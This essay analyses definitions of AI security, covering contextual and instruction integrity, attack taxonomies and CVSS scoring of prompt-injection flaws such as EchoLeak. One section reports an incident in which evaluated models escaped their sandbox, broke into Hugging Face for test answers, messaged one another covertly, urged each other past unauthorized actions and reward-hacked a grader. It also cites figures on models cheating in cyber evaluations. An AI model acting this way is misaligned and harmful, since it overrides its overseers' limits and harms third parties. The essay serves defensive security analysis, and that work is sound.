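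Contextual norms raise a different difficulty, because there may be several right answers, each held by a different person. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to explain to their manager why a project is late. The assistant's context includes an email in which a colleague says they missed a deadline because of cancer treatment. The employee wants a full explanation, and the employer's rules entitle managers to know about absences that affect a project, but the colleague has asked the employee to keep the reason private.

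Nissenbaum's theory helps to describe the dispute. Everyone can agree on the sender, recipient, subject and kind of information, but they disagree about the terms on which the colleague shared it. An engineer has no neutral way to decide who is right.

The colleague's request also brings two of the proposed standards into conflict. Under instruction integrity, the request has no authority over the assistant because it is an instruction inside untrusted content. Under contextual integrity, it is some of the best evidence of the norm the assistant should respect. The assistant could treat the request as information and ask the employee before including the illness. But a dishonest supplier can also write "keep this between us" to stop an accountant from seeing an inflated invoice, so the assistant has to decide whether the secrecy is legitimate.

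Villa and colleagues acknowledge that users, developers and regulators may disagree about their predicate $\phi$, which defines a good result. They allow $\phi$ to combine several requirements, all of which a result must meet:

$$\phi = \phi_{\text{employee}} \wedge \phi_{\text{employer}} \wedge \phi_{\text{colleague}}$$

If the employee insists on including the illness and the colleague forbids it, no result can make $\phi$ true. This has an awkward consequence for their measure of security, which counts only the failures that an attacker adds to those that happen anyway. For this request the system fails every time, so $p = 0$ and the attacker's advantage is

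$$\Pr[\text{attacker wins}] - (1 - p) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

An injected instruction that sent the medical details to a stranger would therefore count for nothing, although all three people would object to it.

A tester can avoid this by focusing on flows that every party would reject, such as the one to the stranger. An employer can also rank the parties' wishes in advance. Software can then check whether the assistant followed that ranking, but not whether the ranking was fair to the colleague.

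Benchmarks of contextual integrity have to settle such disputes in advance by fixing which details are appropriate to share. Even then, leading models revealed up to 69% of the details they should have withheld, and those that revealed fewer often did worse at their tasks, according to the abstract of CIMemories in Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "integrity"*. The same model could also reveal different details when given an identical prompt again, so some of the failures have nothing to do with disputed norms.

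### Failures with no attacker

No stranger wrote to Yue's agent, and attacks may not be the usual cause of damage. The newsletter mrdecentralize (2026) reports that the security company Cyera verified 344 cases of damage by companies' agents between September 2023 and May 2026. Just over half of them, 188, involved no outside attacker. The count starts from publicly reported incidents, and a company may be less likely to notice a quiet theft than a deleted database, so the true proportions could be quite different.

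Researchers disagree about whether such cases belong to security. Villa and colleagues call a failure a safety problem if no attacker has interfered with the system, and reserve "security" for protection against malicious actors other than the model. Allahbakhsh and colleagues also require an adversary, yet they list "agentic misalignment" among adversarial pathways. This seems inconsistent with their requirement unless the agent can be its own adversary.

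Schneier defines the scope differently and includes inadvertent mistakes too. Raghavan and Schneier also list reward hacking among the risks to an agent's decisions. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, and it can happen without an outsider's involvement.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It had weakened their refusals to measure their full ability, and was running them in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had gone to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal".

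Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an ordinary response, although the intruder was unusual. The company found that someone had reached internal datasets and credentials, closed the flaws, replaced the credentials and told the police. It found no sign of tampering with its public models. The triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability was adequate here, because Hugging Face could tell that confidentiality had failed without knowing anyone's motives.

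The definitions classify the failure of OpenAI's own system differently. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed" and names reward hacking as a primary cause. Under Villa and colleagues' definition, OpenAI had a safety failure, even though the same agents were attackers to Hugging Face. Allahbakhsh and colleagues' categories would class the incident as a conventional penetration at Hugging Face and as a model failure, rather than a security failure, at OpenAI. Under Schneier's broader view, both companies had a security failure.

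The agents also influenced one another, which makes it harder to identify an adversary. They were supposed to work separately but found ways to exchange messages, and some adopted goals from other agents. When one agent hesitated over an action it had recognised as unauthorised, another told it to go ahead. Like the stranger's email, that message was an order from a source with no authority, but no person had written it. Under instruction integrity, the agent must not act on it, whether or not anyone meant harm.

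Events earlier that month show why the label can matter. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. Its staff blocked a known route to greater access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to reach the internet and each other. Another team had noticed some of this behaviour in May, but the people leading the July response did not realise how significant it was. They had closed the openings but had not addressed the agents' tendency to look for more. Better isolation alone might have been enough, but after the break-in OpenAI changed both its isolation and its requirements for training and monitoring models.

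A clearer statement of the task might not have prevented the break-in. Some agents reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside the intended scope, but continued anyway. Most already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the grading program would require more. They were trying to meet what they thought was the grader's standard instead of doing what they had reason to think OpenAI wanted.

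The choice of definition may also affect who is held responsible for the damage. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told reporters he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, but The Record expected the incident to raise questions about liability and disclosure. A company required to report only attacks might not disclose an accident that exposed the same data.

This kind of behaviour does not seem confined to one company's models. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the UK AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested tried to cheat in 8% to 14% of cases in its cybersecurity evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a system other than its target in about half of its cheating runs.

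When failures are this common without an attacker, subtracting them can understate the risk. Suppose an agent attacks an outside system in 2% of ordinary runs and 3% of runs with hostile text in the context. Villa and colleagues' measure puts the attacker's advantage at one percentage point. That is the right figure for judging a defence against hostile text, but the owner of the outside system has to plan for the full 3%.

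## Does the choice of framework change what defenders do?

Companies mostly plan their defences from catalogues of attacks, lists of common risks, audit requirements and severity scores. The owner of that outside system will probably do the same rather than start from a definition of security. The triad shapes some of these sources, so the dispute over definitions could still affect which attacks a company prepares for and which flaws it fixes first.

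### Catalogues of attacks, risks and requirements

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), follows the triad closely. It begins with the attacker's goal. Against predictive models, such as spam filters, an attacker may want to break availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy, this field's usual word for confidentiality. For generative models, the taxonomy adds *misuse*, which means getting round restrictions that the system's owner has imposed. Cisco, two of whose staff helped write the 2025 edition, points out that the previous edition already had this category.

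A user who talks a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent is misusing it. Read strictly, the triad is not violated, because no private data leaks, no record changes and the service stays up. But Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation more broadly, as forcing a system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and serve the attacker's instead. A chatbot's objectives presumably include refusing such requests, so misuse might have fitted under integrity anyway.

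This definition of integrity also covers the CV attack and the security assistant's downgraded alert. It is close to the definition of penetration that Allahbakhsh and colleagues proposed a year later as an alternative to the conventional one. A company that adopts NIST's taxonomy therefore gets much of the purpose-based view while keeping the triad's vocabulary.

The taxonomy also provides a small test of whether the triad helps anyone choose a defence. Vassilev and colleagues place indirect prompt injection under three goals. Injected text can make a model run a long, pointless task before it answers (availability), leave a source out of a summary (integrity) or forward email to a stranger (privacy). They give one list of defences for all three. Developers can train the model to rank its sources, try to detect injected text, mark or filter untrusted text, and design the application on the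 assumption that some injections will succeed.

The advice does change with the attacker's route. Against direct prompt injection, a provider can close the attacker's account or limit the number of queries. In an indirect attack, the account usually belongs to the victim, so closing it would only add to the harm. Against poisoned training data, developers can compare what they download with fingerprints the publisher has released. So even in a taxonomy that starts from the triad, a defender finds the relevant advice by working out what the attacker can reach.

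Three other widely used documents are not organised around the triad:

- **OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications** (2025) lists risks. OWASP is a non-profit best known for its list of common flaws in websites. Prompt injection comes first, and an entry called "excessive agency" covers systems with more tools, permissions or independence than their job requires.
- **MITRE ATLAS** lists attackers' techniques and groups them by the purpose they serve in an attack, such as gaining access or getting data out.
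- **ETSI TS 104 223** (2025) lists requirements. ETSI is a European standards body, and its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. One requirement is that the system should have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function.

A team securing the email assistant would use each of these documents differently. With OWASP's list, it might review which tools the assistant has. With ATLAS, it could rehearse the inbox attack step by step and check whether its monitoring detects it. With the ETSI standard, it would have to justify the assistant's permission to send mail. The OWASP and ETSI reviews could easily both lead the team to remove that permission, and so could NIST's advice to assume that injections will succeed.

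A designer can reach much the same limits that Willison and Meta recommend without settling what security means. The documents may differ more in how easily a team can skip a step. NIST's guidance is voluntary and mostly describes options, whereas a company that claims to meet the ETSI standard has to satisfy its mandatory requirements. A company could also change its definition of security and keep using the OWASP and ATLAS lists, since Aydin maps the weaknesses in the extended triad to entries in both.

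Lists like these also influence what testers look for. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026), a plan for testing products that protect AI systems, uses OWASP's 2025 list to define its coverage. A vendor that expects this test has good reason to work on the listed risks first. Whether this makes its customers safer depends on how well the list matches the attacks they face.

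### Cisco's comparison of frameworks

Chang, Saade and colleagues graded several frameworks on seven dimensions in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (December 2025). The table shows the grade counts.

| Framework | Yes | Partial | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| NIST's taxonomy | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| OWASP | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Other industry frameworks | 0 | 6 | 1 |
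| Cisco's own | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Cisco was promoting its own framework, and most of the dimensions closely match that framework's stated design goals. They include coverage of the whole life cycle, systems with several agents, images and sound as well as text, and harmful content as well as attacks. ATLAS gets a "no" for content safety, although it is a catalogue of attack techniques and was not designed to cover harmful content.

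The grades are still a reasonable guide to what each framework covers. A company that runs several agents might want to know that, in Cisco's view, ATLAS does not cover the risks of agents working together. But Chang and colleagues, who assigned the grades, did not measure whether companies that used a framework stopped more attacks.

Chang and colleagues draw on the triad to define AI security and add accountability, by which they mean that people can inspect and control what an agent does. The definition seems to have had little influence on the structure of their framework, which they organise into 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. One objective is "goal hijacking", which describes the inbox attack better than any of the triad's properties.

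### Scoring EchoLeak

The triad affects practice most directly through severity scores, which are calculated partly from it. Companies often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to decide which flaws to repair first. Its base score combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage it does. Scorers rate the damage only by grading the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each as none, low or high. The *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, published by FIRST, the non-profit that maintains the system, gives these grades weights of 0, 0.22 and 0.56.

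NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the National Vulnerability Database that NIST runs, shows how to combine them. If $C$, $I$ and $A$ are the three weights, the combined damage is

$$B = 1 - (1 - C)(1 - I)(1 - A)$$

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the grades behind EchoLeak's two scores, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from NIST. Both organisations agreed that an attacker could carry it out over a network, without difficulty, without a login and without any action by the victim. Those four grades give the exploitability:

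$$E = 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 3.887$$

NIST recorded only a high loss of confidentiality, so $B = 0.56$. For damage that stays within one security boundary, the score is

$$6.42B + E = 3.595 + 3.887 \approx 7.48$$

which CVSS rounds up to 7.5. Microsoft added a low loss of integrity, so $B = 1 - 0.44 \times 0.78 \approx 0.657$, and recorded that the damage crossed a boundary. A different formula applies in that case:

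$$1.08\,\big(7.52(B - 0.029) - 3.25(B - 0.02)^{15} + E\big) \approx 9.29$$

This rounds up to 9.3. Working out the two remaining combinations shows how much each disagreement contributed:

| Loss of integrity | Damage stays within the boundary | Damage crosses the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 (NIST) | 8.6 |
| Low | 8.2 | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

The integrity grade adds 0.7 points in either column, and the boundary adds 1.1. The disagreement about integrity therefore affected the score less than the disagreement about the boundary did, but it still mattered, because EchoLeak reaches 9.0, the threshold for "critical", only with both.

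NIST's taxonomy of attacks and its vulnerability database also seem to use different ideas of integrity. Vassilev and colleagues describe an injection that makes a model collect and leak a user's information as both an integrity attack and a privacy attack. NIST's database recorded no loss of integrity for EchoLeak, which did much the same thing. The scorers may have known little about it, but the example still suggests that NIST applies the term inconsistently.

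The choice of score probably changed little for Microsoft's customers. GCVE's record lists the flaw as affecting an exclusively hosted service, so Microsoft could fix it centrally and customers had no update to schedule. The score would matter more for a flaw in software that companies run themselves, if their policy is to fix critical flaws within days and allow weeks for the rest.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) rated EchoLeak under another scheme, SSVC, which does not grade confidentiality, integrity and availability separately. It rated the technical impact "total", which means that the attacker gains full control of the software's behaviour or can read everything on the system. Full control of behaviour describes what happened to Copilot better than a low loss of integrity does. But CISA applies the label generously. It gave the same rating to a prompt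 injection in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, although the published description mentions only the leak of a private issue (a report or task that outsiders should not see).

### Scoring the downgraded alert

The downgraded alert is harder to score, because nothing leaks and nothing stops working when the intruder's web page gets a serious incident rated as benign. Suppose the attack is as easy to carry out as EchoLeak and its damage stays within one boundary. The score then depends entirely on integrity:

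| Loss of integrity | Combined damage $B$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 0.22 | 5.3 |
| High | 0.56 | 7.5 |

A scorer who reads integrity narrowly could choose "none", because the logs are intact and the assistant changed the rating with permission it was supposed to have. The CVSS formula sets the whole score to zero if the damage is zero, however easy the attack is. Without that rule, the attack would score 3.9 for exploitability alone.

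The official CVSS wording allows a broader reading of integrity. The version 3.1 text, as reproduced in the software library *cvss 2.2.0* on docs.rs, describes integrity as the "trustworthiness and veracity of information". A false "benign" verdict lacks veracity, whoever wrote it. But the definitions of the individual grades mostly concern the modification of data, so a scorer might accept the broad description and still struggle to justify "low" or "high".

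CERT/CC's *Integrity Impact to the Subsequent System*, for CVSS version 4.0, refers to an attacker who "causes unauthorized modification of system data". The intruder did cause the rating to change. Whether the change was unauthorised depends on whether authority means what the access controls allow or what the owner wanted. The argument for an integrity impact would be weaker if the assistant had only shown an analyst a false recommendation, without updating the ticket.

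A scorer who accepts the broad reading might choose "high". CVSS allows that grade even when an attacker can change only some of the data, if the change has a direct and serious consequence. Hiding a break-in from the security team could qualify. The same attack can therefore score 0 or 7.5, the score NIST gave EchoLeak, depending on how the scorer reads one word.

### Deciding what counts as a vulnerability

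Analysts at NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) leave a flaw unscored, rather than scoring it zero, if it has no effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* explains that such a flaw should not have an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue at all. The catalogue gives each publicly known flaw an identifying number, which security teams and their scanning tools use to track what they need to fix.

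The CVE rules are less strict than NIST's description of them. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) defines a vulnerability partly by its harm to the triad, but a second clause covers conditions that let someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". The security team's rule about downgrading serious incidents sounds like such a policy, so the flaw could qualify for a CVE number even if a scorer found no damage to grade.

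Another rule could keep it out, because the ability to get past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique does not normally count as a vulnerability. A vendor could argue that its assistant is such a technique and that the intruder merely evaded it. The rules make an exception for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective, and a customer might argue that the exception applies if a stranger can reverse the assistant's verdict with a single web page.

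The vendor has considerable influence over the result, because other organisations in the programme should normally agree if it decides that its product has a vulnerability. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* uses a version of the definition that mentions the triad but not the violation of a security policy. Under that version, the case again depends on what integrity means.

Vendors also disagree about which part of the system is vulnerable. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that adversarial prompts and poisoned training data look like vulnerabilities but do not fit the CVE definition. CVE Board minutes describe draft guidance on when flaws such as prompt injection should receive a CVE number, and the group behind it thinks most problems arise in applications rather than models. Assigning CVEs to applications gives their developers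 something specific to fix. But a weakness in one popular model could then lead to a separate entry for every affected product, or to none if each developer blames the model.

A vulnerability record has a separate field for the cause of the flaw, which does not depend on the triad. MITRE's category for prompt injection is CWE-1427. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listed 29 vulnerabilities under it in mid-November 2026. EchoLeak's record instead uses CWE-74, an older category for injection attacks in general. A defender who searched only for CWE-1427 would miss EchoLeak, the best-known case, so the more precise category helps only if the people who file the records use it.

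### Newer scoring schemes

CVSS 4.0 separates damage to the flawed system from damage to other systems. This could help with the alert, because the flaw is in the assistant while most of the harm falls on the network it is supposed to protect. But a scorer still has to express the harm as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and an attack that causes no such loss in any system scores zero.

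Version 0.8 of *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, from March 2026, starts from the CVSS 4.0 score and adjusts it for factors such as how independently an agent acts and which tools it can use. These factors are closer to what the Rule of Two covers. An injection that reaches an agent with permission to send money should probably score higher than the same injection in a chatbot with no tools.

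The alert's score depends on how such factors enter the formula. If a scheme multiplies the base score by them, a zero stays zero, and the narrow reading of integrity still decides the result. If a scheme adds them, a harmless flaw in a powerful agent could receive a substantial score. In either case, it would be better to grade the harm the attack does to the system's purpose and then adjust for the agent's powers.

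However, replacing the triad might not make the scores more informative. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, rated 56 attacks on language models using CVSS and three other schemes, including SSVC. The scores varied little between types of attack, which they take as a sign that the schemes are inadequate. SSVC does not grade the three properties separately, so the triad cannot be the only reason the scores varied so little. Another possible explanation is that the three language models whose assessments the study combined gave similar answers whatever the scheme.

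### What practitioners have said

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about how professionals think when they use different lists. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, they surveyed 12 people who worked in security or machine learning about the triad and STRIDE, a list of threats that originated at Microsoft: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining more access than one should have).

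The two lists produced similar priorities. The participants considered confidentiality and integrity more important than availability for the data that goes into a model. Under STRIDE, they thought information disclosure and tampering were the most serious threats, and most of them worried least about denial of service and elevation of privilege. Disclosure is a loss of confidentiality, tampering is a loss of integrity and denial of service is a loss of availability, so STRIDE's extra categories did not change the order.

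This is weak evidence that the choice of list makes no difference. The same people answered both sets of questions, so their answers to one could have influenced their answers to the other. None of them had to defend a system. The researchers recruited some of them at a conference in 2023, before agents with access to email and files were common. Elevation of privilege might rank higher now, since it is probably the STRIDE category closest to an outsider using an assistant's permissions.

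Kakkad and colleagues also found that participants with a security background were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, but they found no such link for a background in machine learning. If that is right, a company might gain more by adding a security specialist to the team than by changing the team's checklist. But the p-values for security education and experience were 0.017 and 0.035, and neither meets the threshold of about 0.008 that a standard correction for the six tests they ran would require.

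The study's academic participants were 15 university students who tried two security puzzles, one of which involved poisoning a chatbot's training data. They became more positive about such puzzles as a way to learn about machine learning. Kakkad and colleagues did not ask them the questions about the triad and STRIDE, so the study cannot show whether academics and practitioners use these lists differently.

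### Comparing defenders directly

Neither Kakkad and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues gave defenders the same system and different frameworks. Allahbakhsh and colleagues did not do so for their objective-based tests either. An experiment of this kind could work as follows:

1. Researchers build one email assistant and recruit security teams with similar experience.
2. They assign each team at random to the triad, OWASP's list, the four properties that Qu and colleagues proposed, or the Rule of Two. Another group gets general security advice of the same length, in case any checklist helps.
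3. Every team has the same time and budget to change the assistant, and records which controls it chose and why.
4. Separate attackers, who do not know which framework a team used, study each finished design and adapt their attacks to it.
5. The researchers count harms that they listed in advance in plain terms, such as a stranger receiving a private file or a user losing a day's email. They also measure how many ordinary tasks the assistant still completes.

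The plain terms matter because a count of "integrity violations" would favour whichever framework defined integrity most conveniently. The measure of usefulness is needed because a team could stop every attack by switching the assistant off. The record of controls would show whether the frameworks led to different designs, even if attackers did equally well under each framework.

The experiment would need many teams. Suppose attackers break 60% of the designs in one group and 30% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about this many teams in each group:

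$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.7)}{(0.6 - 0.3)^2} \approx 39$$

Five groups would require nearly 200 teams. Running thousands of attacks on each design would not reduce that number much, because all the attacks on one design test the same team's decisions. A first study could compare just two frameworks, with about 80 teams.

A cheaper experiment could examine severity scores alone. Researchers could give professional scorers the same 30 descriptions of attacks on AI systems. Half of the scorers would use a narrow definition of integrity and half a broad one, and each would choose the five flaws a company should repair first. If both groups chose nearly the same five, the definition would matter much less than the alert's range of 0 to 7.5 suggests.
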